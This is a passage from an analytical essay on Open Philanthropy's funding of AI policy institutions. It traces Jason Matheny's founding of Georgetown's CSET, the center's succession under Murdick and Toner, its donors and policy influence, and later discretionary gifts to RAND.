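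The narrowness of the research seems to have been less of a problem than the 2016 plan might have suggested. Professors can't easily order colleagues and doctoral students to work on one theory, so the center's people were able to move into robustness, recommendation systems and language models while Russell kept to his principles. But this made the center's work less concentrated. A dedicated institute with the same money could have put a dozen full-time researchers on assistance games and found out sooner whether they work at scale. In 2022, six years in, Russell still described the new model as in "only the first phase" of becoming a practical framework, and the first experiments with real people were recent.

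Tenure also kept Russell in place. Many directors of young organizations leave within a few years, but he has led this one for a decade, and no employer is likely to push him out. The center will still face key-person risk when he leaves. Abbeel or Dragan could presumably run a Berkeley center, but the guiding theory and the textbook are Russell's, and he is the one governments invite. He is now in his mid-sixties, and the five-year renewal from 2021 ends in 2026.

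## Jason Matheny and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, DC, that advises policymakers on what new technologies, mainly AI, mean for national and international security. Open Philanthropy funded its launch in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years, about ten times the size of its first five-year grant to Russell's center. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had recently run the US intelligence community's research agency. He led the center until 2021, when he left for a job in the White House.

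### From malaria to the intelligence agencies

In a talk to effective altruists, Matheny (2017) recalled that he had planned to become an architect. Soon after college he came across an abandoned copy of a 1993 World Bank report, which compared how much healthy life different treatments provided for the same money. The differences were so large that he gave up architecture for global health and spent several years working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mostly in South Asia.

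In 2002 scientists built a virus from its chemical parts for the first time. The longest virus they could build was polio, which already had a vaccine, but Matheny and his colleagues worried that someone would use the method to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza. He began working on defenses against engineered diseases, then moved to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival. He concluded that he wasn't especially good at that research and could do more by getting money to people who were "smarter than me", so he joined the government.

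A biography published with Matheny's 2016 talk at another effective altruism conference lists a doctorate in applied economics and a master's in public health from Johns Hopkins, and an MBA from Duke. He had also co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports new agricultural biotechnology.

In government, Matheny worked at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays outside researchers to attempt hard technical problems for the spy agencies. He began as a program manager, rose to run an office and became director in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny*. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he explained that the agency hires "entrepreneurial program managers", gives each a budget and a great deal of freedom, and looks for problems with between a 5% and a 50% chance of success. Competing research teams are judged by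 the same measurements, and the agency stops paying the ones that fall behind. One biologist had more than $50 million for a program to screen orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and spent a quarter of it testing whether the work was making any difference.

At IARPA, Matheny had spent years doing something close to people-based giving. The agency trusted a person to choose the problem, but it could compare the resulting research with that of rival teams. Open Philanthropy would have no such comparison when it paid for a single new think tank, and it might wait years to see whether the advice was any good.

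Under him, the agency also required anyone proposing a program to consider whether the United States would regret developing the technology if someone stole it. His best-known project was a set of forecasting tournaments in which tens of thousands of people made several million predictions about world events. The average of a large group's forecasts proved very hard to beat. Thousands of intelligence analysts later used similar tools, but by 2023 Matheny knew of no such effort still running in the US agencies. He thought these tools fall out of use unless they have a senior protector and their own budget.

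By 2019 Matheny had some experience in policy as well as research. He had co-chaired the task force behind the White House's 2016 plan for AI research, according to Georgetown University's launch announcement. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had nominated him, according to a biography reproduced in LittleSis' *Jason Matheny has/had a position (Founding Director)*.

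### The January 2019 decision

Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, covers the director in much more detail than the Berkeley grant page did. Open Philanthropy credited Matheny with unusual attention to the risks of emerging technologies, a broad interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, and strong government and national security credentials, and believed that he combined these "to a unique degree".

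Open Philanthropy checked Matheny's standing by talking to leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking. It described these conversations as effectively reference checks and held them on background, so it could use what they said but not name them. This was a sensible way to evaluate someone whose best work might be secret, and it brought in opinions from outside the funder's own circle. But outsiders can't tell how many people spoke or how well they knew him. Matheny told Statecraft that careers in this field depend heavily on trust between individuals, because it can take years to see whether a policy worked and it is hard to isolate one person's contribution. Open Philanthropy could therefore learn from the references that officials trusted Matheny, but probably not how much his advice had improved their decisions.

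The claim of uniqueness depends on how many requirements the funder set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people had the necessary standing, one in 20 of them was unusually worried about technological risk, and one in 50 of those shared the funder's interest in cost-effective altruism. The first two requirements leave 50 candidates, and the third leaves one. Open Philanthropy had a good reason for the third, since a director who shares a funder's aims is less likely to use its money for something else. But that requirement also favored a man who gave talks at effective altruism conferences over an equally able official who had never heard of them. Open Philanthropy mentions no other candidate on the grant page.

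Open Philanthropy wanted a policy center because it expected governments to face more demands for action on AI, with effects that would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It also thought that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whose argument is that being ahead of a rival does not prevent accidents. Nor does it prevent what Danzig calls emergent effects, which nobody can find in any single part of a system. Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and first strikes by a country afraid of losing its weapons. (It had also paid for outreach about Danzig's report, so its evidence on what Washington was getting wrong came partly from its own grantee.)

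The student newspaper The Hoya reported that the grant was the largest Open Philanthropy had ever made. Its only previous grant to Georgetown was $250,000 for research on marijuana legalization. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new center needs a long commitment, and called the grant the best chance it expected to see for some time to fill one of the most important gaps in the field. It published no numerical forecast for this grant, though it had published one for the much smaller Berkeley grant.

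The funder published its reservations. It expected a new organization to meet unforeseen problems, and it worried that the center's advice might come too early to be useful or might even do harm. It also considered leadership even more important than usual because the organization was new, and wrote of Matheny, "Were he to depart, we would need to reconsider our support". The funder thus openly acknowledged key-person risk, although the page mentions no right to take back money already given.

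### Who thought of it

Helen Toner, the center's first director of strategy, gave an early account of its origins in a podcast interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). The first factor she cited was demand from officials in Washington, who had to form views on AI along with dozens of other subjects and found it hard to tell good analysis from clichés. The second was Matheny, who knew the technology, understood how Washington worked and was able to come in and lead. The third was Georgetown, which had a strong reputation in security studies, good connections to decision-makers and an enthusiastic dean at its School of Foreign Service.

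Jordan Schneider, who hosts a podcast on China and technology, offered a simpler theory when he interviewed Toner in 2025 for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. He thought the center "only exists because of Jason Matheny". In his view, the funders were not thinking at all about the security risks of China's progress in AI, and it took an exceptional person they trusted to persuade them to build something. Toner neither accepted nor disputed the theory.

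Schneider had spent years arguing, without much success, that competition with China mattered. He therefore knows first-hand how people in the field reacted, but he also has a reason to believe that the messenger counted for more than the message. Part of his theory looks too strong. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists Open Philanthropy's support for Danzig's work at a Washington security think tank in 2017 and again in 2018. Toner had also worked for Open Philanthropy on AI policy and had been interested in AI and national security for a few years before the center opened. The funder evidently knew about the subject, even if it was less interested in China than Schneider would have liked.

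A narrower version of his theory is more convincing. Any think tank could have met the demand in Washington, so that demand doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy put $55 million into a single new organization. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny's leadership contributed "substantially" to its case, and Toner called his arrival really important. Without him, the funder might well have kept making small grants to existing think tanks.

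The public accounts do not say who first proposed the center. Joel Hellman, the dean, told The Hoya that Georgetown's networks had attracted "the group working on this", so the group existed before it had a host. Georgetown University said it had competed with a number of other top-25 universities. Toner heard about the opportunity while she was living in Beijing in 2018. Her remark that Matheny was able to "come in and lead it" could mean that the plan existed before he agreed to run it, but a few words in an interview are weak evidence. Open Philanthropy was backing a founder who already had a plan if Matheny brought it the idea, but if the idea came from its own staff, they searched for a founder and chose Matheny.

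Toner's move to the center raises a question about conflicts of interest. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, advising policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy, before she went to Beijing as an affiliate of an Oxford research center and then joined Matheny. The grant page includes her former job in its list of the founding team, but it doesn't disclose whether she had any part in the decision, whether she was close to the staff who made it, or whether anyone stepped aside. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant and someone else wrote the page, which he and the center's staff reviewed before publication. Open Philanthropy had stopped writing publicly about personal relationships in 2017, so these omissions are not evidence either way about what it did in private.

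### A data team beside an analysis team

Matheny hired quickly. The plan in February 2019 was for about 20 researchers, and by July the center had about 30 people. Many came from the security agencies. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy plans at the Pentagon. Matheny also listed recruits from DeepMind and OpenAI in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*.

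Open Philanthropy's case for the grant relied on this team as well as on its leader. Karnofsky had wanted an outline of projects mainly as evidence about the applicant. A list of recruits is better evidence, because each person on it had looked at the plan and decided to take the risk. Matheny put great weight on hiring. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, he said that most of the variation in how projects turn out comes from the people working on them. He looked for kindness as well as brilliance, since a brilliant but unpleasant researcher drives away the others.

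Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the center's analysis team chose questions and wrote reports, while its data science team collected openly available material for the analysts, including research papers, investment records, job postings and résumés. The center was betting that intelligence agencies, which are used to working with secrets, had overlooked much of what was publicly available. By combining these sources, its staff hoped to use counts instead of impressions to judge which countries were gaining researchers, money and computing power. Few think tanks had a data team like this, and it is hard to run one on small grants because the data cost money long before the first report appears.

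Most of the center's work went into projects that lasted several months. Researchers talked to officials about what they needed, then settled on a version of the question that the researchers could answer. They planned to publish a long report with a shorter companion, such as a newspaper article. A new report was also an excuse to ask for a meeting. The center also gave agencies quick answers to specific questions. Matheny told Statecraft that the reports copied the style of RAND, a much older policy research organization, down to the font.

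As an official, Matheny had made high-stakes decisions about new technologies with less data and analysis than he wanted, because he was short of time or could not reach the right experts. He designed the center to give his former colleagues what he had lacked. Its offices were to be near the Capitol. Its research had three streams: how countries compared in science and industry, how talent and knowledge moved between them, and how AI would affect other strategic technologies such as cyber weapons.

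The center's other main aim was to train people for government. Toner said that very few people understood machine learning and could also hold a useful conversation with an undersecretary of defense. The center hired early-career research fellows, put them in charge of projects and hoped that they would move on to government jobs. Undergraduates and graduate students helped with the research. This resembled the training of doctoral students at Berkeley but was faster, since a fellow could finish several projects and take a job in an agency in less time than a student needs for a doctorate.

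Open Philanthropy seems to have left Matheny largely free to run the center. Schneider told him that the funder had given it "a lot of latitude" in its early years, and Matheny agreed that CSET had a larger share of unrestricted money than RAND. The center used some of this freedom to choose its subject. It considered biotechnology but left it to a group at Johns Hopkins that was already doing excellent work, and it considered quantum computing and hypersonic weapons as later subjects. It then committed to AI for two years. Toner said that the center would move to another technology if AI were to "do a bit of a blockchain" and lose relevance. This was a reasonable precaution in 2019, and a grant for a fixed list of AI reports would not have allowed it.

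### From a question about talent to visa proposals

For example, many officials were asking how much AI expertise the United States and China had, and how the United States could get more. In an early project, the center broke these questions into things it could measure, such as where students and researchers lived, how they moved between countries and how immigration rules seemed to affect them.

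One of the fellows then studied the rules in detail, including the conditions of each visa and the steps from student status to permanent residence. By July 2019 the center was preparing to recommend changes to the H-1B visa for skilled workers, the green card process and how the agencies that screen applicants spend their money. Toner thought recommending specific changes was an underappreciated service. Decision-makers often have no time to work out specific options, so it helps to give them three changes they can adopt.

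The center's draft research had some policy use before it was published. A few months after the launch, Toner testified to the US-China commission, which reports to Congress on the risks of dealing with China. The commission's questions closely matched subjects the center was already studying, and she took her answers from colleagues' unfinished reports.

The work's effects are harder to establish. ChinaTalk named the center its "Think Tank of the Year" in 2022, and Schneider praised its use of evidence on immigration and chip controls for influencing the wider debate in Washington. The award and praise are good evidence that people read the reports, but they don't connect any report to a change in the visa rules. Founders Pledge went further in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, finding evidence that the center had improved US policy and noting that several of its staff had moved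 to government jobs. But its first reason for recommending the center was that Open Philanthropy, which it calls its research partner, also recommended it. The staff moves are easier to verify than the policy influence, and they were one of the grant's declared goals.

### The danger of advising too early

Unlike Karnofsky's imaginary long shots, which could fail only by achieving nothing, advice to governments can make things worse. Open Philanthropy worried that drawing attention to AI and security could bring on regulation before anyone knew what good regulation would look like. It believed that Matheny's team shared its caution and would communicate carefully.

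Muehlhauser put numbers on the problem in the later post on AI governance. Take a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.

Now suppose that a third of the chance of doing nothing is really a chance of doing equally large harm. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20.

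The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth half as much as the first. Muehlhauser wrote that he faced this kind of uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas. For example, he didn't know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. A director's judgment matters more under these conditions because the director also has to judge when to keep quiet.

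The center's first recommendations were modest, and more likely to delay bad rules than to speed them up. It asked the US standards agency, NIST, to develop a national facility for testing AI products and to work on technical standards for safety and reliability. Toner's main message to the US-China commission was that AI was too general a technology, and its research too open, for the government to keep it inside the country. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any proposal and seeing whether it still made sense.

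By 2020 the center was also writing about export controls on semiconductors. This is consistent with Toner's argument, because chips are much easier to control than software. Matheny explained why in 2023, when he told the United States Studies Centre that a couple of companies supplied the most advanced AI chips, that the chips were made in Taiwan, and that the tools for making them came mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. But chip controls involve the government heavily in AI, and Open Philanthropy hoped better advice would reduce the danger of arms races, among others, so people who share all of its aims could still disagree about whether such controls help.

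The center also had to answer officials' questions. Open Philanthropy had funded it partly to correct a preoccupation with technological superiority, but much of its early research compared America with China because officials were asking about that. Matheny tried to address both competition and safety. He told Georgetown that current AI systems were worrying because they were brittle, likely to produce "digital Flubber" rather than the killer machines of science fiction, and that the country needed to compete while cooperating with others on safety. Choosing topics by listening to officials gains an organization their attention but risks reinforcing the concerns it was supposed to moderate. The early accounts don't show which effect was stronger.

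The worry that the grant was premature looks weaker in hindsight. Matheny said in 2023 that ChatGPT had made AI concrete for elected officials in a way that years of earlier work had not. CSET was almost four years old when ChatGPT appeared, and it already had data, published research and former staff in government. A funder that waited for obvious demand would have had to build all of this in a hurry.

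### A research manager with the right contacts

The term "policy entrepreneur", which Open Philanthropy did not use for Matheny, fits him only in part. Policy entrepreneurs usually have a proposal that they want officials to adopt. Matheny had joined IARPA to get money to better researchers, and his main work there was choosing people and problems to fund. His center promised nonpartisan analysis on whatever officials needed, and Toner did not expect most of its value to come from brilliant new ideas.

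The forecasting tournaments are the best argument for the label. Matheny found an idea in the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won over skeptical superiors, tested it in public and got thousands of analysts to use it. He also helped write the White House's research plan, and while he ran the center he sat on a commission that Congress had created to study AI. His seat there let him bring the center's findings directly to people drafting recommendations, an advantage few think tank directors have. He thought about influence much as Karnofsky thought about grants, telling an audience in 2017 that even a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth a billion dollars in expectation.

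Matheny was perhaps a research manager who had acquired a policy entrepreneur's contacts, and the center needed both the management skills and the contacts. The data team and the tested methods look like the work of someone from IARPA. His knowledge of how Washington works led to the hires from the CIA and the Pentagon, the offices near the Capitol and the habit of asking officials what they needed. A scholar of Russell's standing could have recruited excellent researchers to Georgetown, but would have found it harder to know which questions an overworked official would read about.

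The same background made him likely to leave. IARPA limits most staff to about five years, and Matheny never stayed longer than that in any post there. In the 2017 public talk, he recommended "continuous cycling throughout a career" between government, industry, universities and nonprofits, so that each could learn from the others. In 2021, about two years into Open Philanthropy's five-year grant, he joined the Biden White House to work on technology and national security, and Murdick took over the center. That August, Open Philanthropy increased its support to a total of more than $100 million, which CSET described as a vote of confidence in its work.

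## The Georgetown center after Matheny left

CSET announced Jason Matheny's move to the White House on March 8, 2021, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He was about 26 months into Open Philanthropy's five-year grant. He became deputy assistant to the president, coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The move had a clear attraction, since the national commission on AI, of which he was a member, had just recommended changes to federal policy, and FedScoop pointed out that he would now help oversee them. Dewey Murdick, who ran the center's data science team, became interim director.

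Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. If the center's value came mostly from him, its work and funding should have suffered after he left.

### The odds of keeping a director

Key-person risk depends on how likely the person is to leave and on how much of the organization's value would go too. Suppose a director has a 15% chance of leaving each year. (This number is illustrative, not an estimate for Matheny or for think tanks in general.) The chance of staying through a five-year grant is then

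0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44,

or about 44%. Even with a fairly settled director, the funder is more likely than not to see a change before the money runs out. If the yearly chance of leaving is 25%, the director stays for all five years only 24% of the time. The higher figure is arguably closer for Matheny, given how often he had changed posts.

To estimate the cost, suppose that the director always completes the first year and leaves, if at all, at the end of a year. At 15%, the expected time in the job is

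1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + 0.85⁴ ≈ 3.7 years.

On average, somebody else runs the center for the other 1.3 years, or 26% of the grant period. The funder loses about 13% of the value it hoped for if the center does half as much good without its founder, and about 5% if it does 80% as much.

A funder that wants a director the White House would also like to hire can't do much about the chance that the director will leave. It has more influence over what remains afterwards, because it can pay for a strong team and give that team time to build something. The calculation also counts every departure as a loss, which is too pessimistic for a center partly meant to prepare people for government jobs like the one Matheny took.

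### The funder's response

Open Philanthropy had added $8 million for general support in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* still names Matheny as the center's leader. In August, five months after he left, it recommended another $38.92 million over three years. With the original $55 million, the three grants come to about $101.9 million, and Open Philanthropy committed 38% of that after Matheny's departure. (CSET and The Hoya put the August increase slightly higher, at $42 million.)

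The center's first grant had about 29 months left, and about $27 million of it would have remained if the center had spent it at an even rate. Open Philanthropy could therefore have watched Murdick for a year before deciding.

Open Philanthropy published almost nothing about its reasons for the August funding. It wrote that the money would add to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI, but mentioned neither Matheny's departure nor his successor, although it had discussed the director at length in 2019. The center's staff explained more. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant was "basically a risk" and the new one was "validation funding". Tessa Baker, the center's director of operations, said the increase depended on the funder's trust that CSET would pursue the mission in the grant agreement.

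By then CSET was an established institution. It said it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, and its former employees worked at the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress. Open Philanthropy also already knew of Murdick. It had listed him first among Matheny's recruits in 2019, and his record included directing science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as well as his government work. The center called him interim director in the spring and director by late August, so the university settled the succession at about the time Open Philanthropy decided on the funding.

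Another possibility is that the warning never meant much. Open Philanthropy had promised only to reconsider, which it could have done quickly. It was also spending more on AI generally. In 2021 it more than doubled the annual rate of its support for Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, where the director had not changed.

Open Philanthropy most likely made the August grant because it valued the organization and trusted Murdick. If it had still thought everything depended on Matheny, it would hardly have added so much money so soon after he left. The grant is good evidence that the funder expected the center to survive his departure. Whether it did has to be judged from the following years, because five months was too short a time to see how the center would do without him. Much of the research it published that summer must have begun while he was there.

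### Murdick's four and a half years

Murdick led the center until September 2025, and it did not shrink when Matheny left. CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff and more than 250 reports since its founding. That works out to about 55 reports a year after August 2021, compared with about 45 a year before. The early figure includes the months when the center was still hiring, so the increase may not mean much. In 2023, the center's researchers gave over 300 briefings and testified eight times.

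Under Murdick, the center expanded its agenda to include biotechnology, which Matheny had left to others. Its researchers studied risky research on pathogens and China's collection of biological data. In 2021 Murdick had praised the center's funding for letting researchers choose important topics without tying them to short-term deliverables.

He had run the data team, and as director he also made the data work public. The center released Scout, a tool for finding and summarizing Chinese technology news, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and standards. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a dataset on cybersecurity workers that the center's staff built from more than 513 million LinkedIn profiles. By the end of 2023, the center had translated 510 foreign documents, most of them Chinese, and published 192 of the translations.

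The center also became a grantmaker. Helen Toner, its first director of strategy, ran a program that paid outside researchers to work on technical questions with policy uses. One grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, helped the AI company Anthropic and the British government run a test using software that lets outsiders examine a private model without exposing its secrets.

In 2024 Murdick broadened the center's audience from US officials to include more business leaders, philanthropists and regional policymakers, saying that technology affects every part of society. A year earlier he had written that the center would diversify its funding, and more contacts would presumably help with that.

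### Toner and frontier AI

CSET appointed Toner interim executive director from September 2, 2025 (CSET 2025). Murdick stayed at Georgetown as a professor of the practice and began researching how students can work with AI without losing the habit of critical thinking (Georgetown University, *Dewey Murdick*). Toner was still interim when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. By July, CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director.

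Both of Matheny's successors came from the team he assembled in 2019. Of the seven recruits Open Philanthropy named that year, only Toner and the China specialist William Hannas are still on the staff, though Michael Sulmeyer is a faculty affiliate.

The 2026 directory has 56 names, but seven belong to affiliates and non-resident fellows. That leaves about 49 staff, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2023.

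| | Jason Matheny | Dewey Murdick | Helen Toner |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | January 2019 to March 2021 | March 2021 to September 2025 | Since September 2025 |
| Staff | More than 50 in August 2021, soon after he left | 63 in 2023 | About 49 in July 2026 |
| Research | AI and security, China, skilled workers, computer chips | The same subjects, plus biotechnology and more public data tools | The same subjects, with more on frontier AI |

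Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that she came from the AI safety community but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled". People who are AGI-pilled believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, is coming soon and will change nearly everything. Toner was hiring someone to work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day and what might soon follow them, and she hoped to do more of this work. She did not plan to publish predictions of AGI by a particular year, but she thought policymakers should consider the possibility that it would come soon enough to matter to them.

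She had a practical reason for the change. In a CSET interview, she recalled that researchers once had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones. Now they could study fairly advanced systems directly, which made the subject suitable for a center that relies on data.

Few of the center's staff expected AGI soon, which is a little surprising for a center created under a program on the risks of advanced AI. Matheny's departure probably did not cause this, since he had staffed the center to answer officials' questions, which in 2019 were seldom about AGI. A staff that mostly predicted AGI soon might well have found those officials harder to reach. But this staffing also meant that the center had done less work on AGI when the subject became urgent. In July 2025, shortly before Toner took over, the center held a private workshop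 on using AI to automate AI research. CSET (2026) described such automation as an increasingly central concern among AI insiders that was still largely missing from policy discussions.

After a strategic review, Toner chose four priorities. Three continued established work on the American and Chinese technology industries, the responsible use of AI for national security, and the analysis of scientific data. As part of the scientific data work, the center began Project ATLAS, which uses language models to organize the world's research papers and spot new areas of activity. The fourth priority, expanding frontier AI research, was the main change of direction, though it had precedents under Murdick, including a 2023 workshop with Google DeepMind.

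The data team has lasted through all three directors, and eleven of the current staff have data or software jobs. The center has also kept its knowledge of China. For its best-known recent study, which required both, researchers used language models to help analyze nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by China's military. They found that state-owned companies won the largest contracts, but most contracts went to private companies and universities outside the traditional defense industry. Toner argued that an individual with a chatbot still could not do such work as well, because a larger team can test several models and check the results.

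The center also has no house view, so its researchers can disagree in public, even on contentious subjects. Toner credited Murdick with setting the example. Having no house view makes succession easier, since the staff don't have to adopt new opinions when the director changes. But a funder with a particular worry, such as the loss of control over advanced AI, has less assurance that a center like this will keep working on it.

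### A different set of donors

The center's reliance on one funder may have been a greater risk than its reliance on Matheny. Open Philanthropy's first grant averaged $11 million a year. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, another long-standing supporter, promised $5 million over five years for the center's work on AI and cybersecurity. In October 2024, Hewlett gave $275,000 for one year, according to its *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology*.

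The center's list of 2025 donors does not include Coefficient Giving, either under that name or its earlier one, Open Philanthropy. Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave between $100,000 and $999,999, as did Hewlett and two other foundations. The minimum amounts for all the listed donors add up to only about $2.4 million, although the top category has no upper limit. The list covers gifts made during 2025, and CSET had expected its 2021 agreement with Open Philanthropy to last through that year, so earlier grants may still have been covering some of its costs.

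The smaller staff may reflect a tighter budget, but people leave think tanks for many reasons. The center survived Matheny's departure with its original funder's support and tens of millions of dollars already promised. It has had much less time to show that it can operate without that funder.

Apple and Nvidia were among the center's smaller new donors in 2025. Nvidia's gift raises a possible conflict of interest because the center studies export controls on the kind of chips that Nvidia sells, but it was under $15,000, too little to buy much influence. CSET's *Funding Policy* also requires donors to respect its intellectual independence and bases the research agenda on questions from policymakers and the staff's own ideas. A greater danger is that several smaller donors will each want visible results from their gifts, and the center will lose some of the freedom it had when one funder paid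 for nearly everything.

### Who gets credit for a policy

There is plenty of evidence that officials use the center's work. By CSET's count, the national commission on AI cited 21 of the center's publications in its 2021 final report. The number is impressive, but Matheny served on the commission while he led the center, so the commission wasn't fully independent of it.

Toner's examples are smaller and easier to believe. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in foreign technology, the center asked officials whether they had the information needed to enforce those limits. A government agency told the center that one of the center's explainers had directly influenced the choice of terms in an important policy document. Officials also valued the center's public reports because they could share a link, which they often could not do with their own classified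 work. The center's contribution in these cases is fairly clear, but the public benefit is hard to measure.

The larger claims about the center's influence are harder to test. Murdick wrote that early research on semiconductor supply chains "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That may be true, but Congress had many other reasons to subsidize chip factories, including pandemic shortages. Founders Pledge had the same difficulty judging CSET's influence on a set of AI principles. The supporting documents listed two CSET staff as consultants, but Founders Pledge found no detailed analysis of the center's role and took the listing as some evidence of a good reputation.

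The center's former staff may have had more influence than any of its reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Ben Buchanan, who had directed the center's cybersecurity project, into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow university employees. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Any credit the center deserves for those restrictions is largely due to Matheny's and Buchanan's departures.

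This route to influence also drew criticism. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of the center's early work, had invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that AI fellows in government might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethical rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner conceded that these ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. That is a fair point, and Open Philanthropy chose Matheny in this way. A funder that picks people who share its aims does not need to instruct them when they enter government, and outsiders will struggle to distinguish the funder's influence from the officials' own convictions.

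Other think tanks have since adopted parts of the center's approach. Toner pointed to data visualization and translation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and to a large program on technology and security at RAND, which Matheny now runs. She had hoped from the beginning that others would imitate the center and saw this as proof that the model worked, but she acknowledged that the imitators were now competitors.

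## Gifts to RAND to be spent at Matheny's discretion

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 to run RAND, a nonprofit research institution based in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy, mostly for governments. He became its sixth president on July 5, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led it since 2011 (RAND, 2022). He was still president in April 2026 (RAND, 2026).

RAND did not need Open Philanthropy to survive. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal 2025, about 71% of it from US federal agencies. Most RAND research has a sponsor, so a president who wants to study something no client has asked about needs donations. Matheny arrived with such interests. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) lists his priorities as making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's term for the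 shrinking role of facts in public life. Open Philanthropy made its first gift nine months after he started.

### Eight gifts

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion". It explained in one sentence that it had been impressed with Matheny's work at IARPA, at Georgetown and in the White House, and believed RAND was well placed to use the money. Seven more discretionary gifts followed.

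| Date | Amount | Where Matheny put the money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training program and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, the Pardee RAND Graduate School and a new China research center |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training program and the research fund |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
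| August 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center |
| August 2024 | $3.4 million over two years | A forecasting platform |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| Date uncertain | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| **Total** | **$49.4 million** | |

Tax filings support the general scale. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, totaling $39.3 million. The two totals need not match, because a foundation can pay a gift in installments and Good Ventures does not fund everything Open Philanthropy recommends.

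In September 2025, Open Philanthropy made a further gift of $10 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. The money was for Canary, a program that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the description does not mention Matheny's discretion. The gift brings the total to $59.4 million.

The eight discretionary gifts equal about a tenth of RAND's revenue for one year, but they were large compared with the donations it received. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, an article from 2020, put philanthropic contributions to RAND at $9.9 million. RAND reported $59.2 million in contributions for fiscal 2025. Matheny can't take all the credit for the increase, since RAND had begun a campaign to raise $400 million before he arrived.

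### How a discretionary gift works

The funder gives money to the institution and names the leader who will allocate it among programs, then publishes a short note on the leader's choices. In October 2023, for example, Matheny divided $10.5 million among a training program, a graduate school, a China center and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists all four but does not give the amount for each.

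Matheny probably had less freedom than the wording suggests. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team recommended the $14 million, and all of it went to biosecurity. Its forecasting team recommended the $3.4 million in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*, and all of that went to forecasting. Such a close match would be unlikely if Matheny had ignored where the money came from. Most likely he and the program officers discussed the uses beforehand, and the discretion let him change the plans later. This would fit Karnofsky's practice of asking for an outline and then giving without restrictions.

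Open Philanthropy had once funded RAND very differently, by supporting a specific study. In 2014 Vermont's governor signed a law that required a report on the consequences of legalizing marijuana but provided no money for it. State officials found $20,000. Beau Kilmer, who co-directed RAND's drug policy center, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and Good Ventures supplied the missing $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* gives the lead researcher, the likely contents, the deadline of January 15, 2015 and the main risks, including that Vermont might not legalize marijuana and that RAND's rates seemed fairly high. Open Philanthropy described the biosecurity gift, which was about 136 times as large, in a few sentences.

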